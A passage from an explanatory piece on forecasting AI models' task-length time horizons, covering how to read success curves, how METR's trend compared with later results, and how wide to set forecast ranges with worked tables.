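- If a model levels off below 100% on short tasks, some of its failures have nothing to do with length. Refusals, misread instructions and broken tasks are likely causes.
- If the curves have different slopes, the models probably make different kinds of errors or face different mixtures of easy and hard tasks. Their 80% and 50% horizons will then grow at different rates, and a forecast for one won't carry over to the other.
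- If several models dip at the same task length before rescaling, that length contains unusually hard instances, or the scale itself is uneven, as human time is between 2 and 30 minutes.
- If one curve drops abruptly to zero, the tester should look for a token limit.

A different set-up can cause any of these differences, so testers should first compare models under the same conditions. If a new model departs from the shared curve, testers have reason to stop extrapolating until they find out why. The model may be using a different method, in which case results from older models would be little help in predicting where it will fail.

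### How forecasts have done

METR's original trend was too slow. Starting from o3's 50% time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 12 hours by November 2026, roughly a third of the reported 40 hours or so. The error is larger when expressed as a success rate on 40-hour tasks. Assuming a constant failure rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 10% of them, while one with a 40-hour horizon would complete 50%.

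On a fixed test, a forecast that is a few months late can miss the score by a wide margin. Suppose a score follows a logistic curve and takes eight months to climb from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who has the right curve but places it six months too late will predict 30% when the score is already 92%.

The comparison with METR's trend covers one period of fast progress, so it doesn't show that forecasts will always be too low. Forecasts can also be too high, especially when they concern everyday jobs rather than benchmarks. Naam found that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, gave task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google recorded on real work.

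### How wide to make the range

A forecaster should first put a range on the horizon and only then convert it into a success rate. Suppose a model completes 20 steps half the time, that this figure could be off by a factor of two either way, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months. A year later, the horizon could be anywhere from 33 to 403 steps, with a middle value of 115. With a constant error rate, that gives:

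| Task length | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 steps | 12% | 55% | 84% |
| 1,000 steps | almost 0% | 0.2% | 18% |

The uncertainty about the horizon is the same in every row, but the range of success rates is widest at 100 steps, where the forecaster expects the cliff. A forecast of "55%, give or take ten points" would be far too confident there. At 10 steps, a fairly narrow range is reasonable.

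This range assumes that the trend continues. A new tool or method needs its own scenario. Suppose there is a 15% chance that such an advance multiplies the horizon by 100. The middle estimate at 1,000 steps is then 0.2% without the advance and 94% with it. The average is 14%, which is far from both estimates, so it is better to publish both with their probabilities. For a safety decision, the 15% chance of the advance matters more than the average score.

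Progress could also slow, and it is hard to predict when from early data. METR points out that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where the curve will level off. Forecasters should include slower growth in their range of predictions even if growth has not slowed so far.

A forecaster can use past models to check whether the stated range is wide enough, by hiding the newest models, predicting their horizons from the older ones, and counting how often the true values fall inside the range. If a 90% range has contained only six of the last ten results, it is too narrow. This test can't account for a method nobody has used yet, so the scenario for a new tool still depends on judgement.
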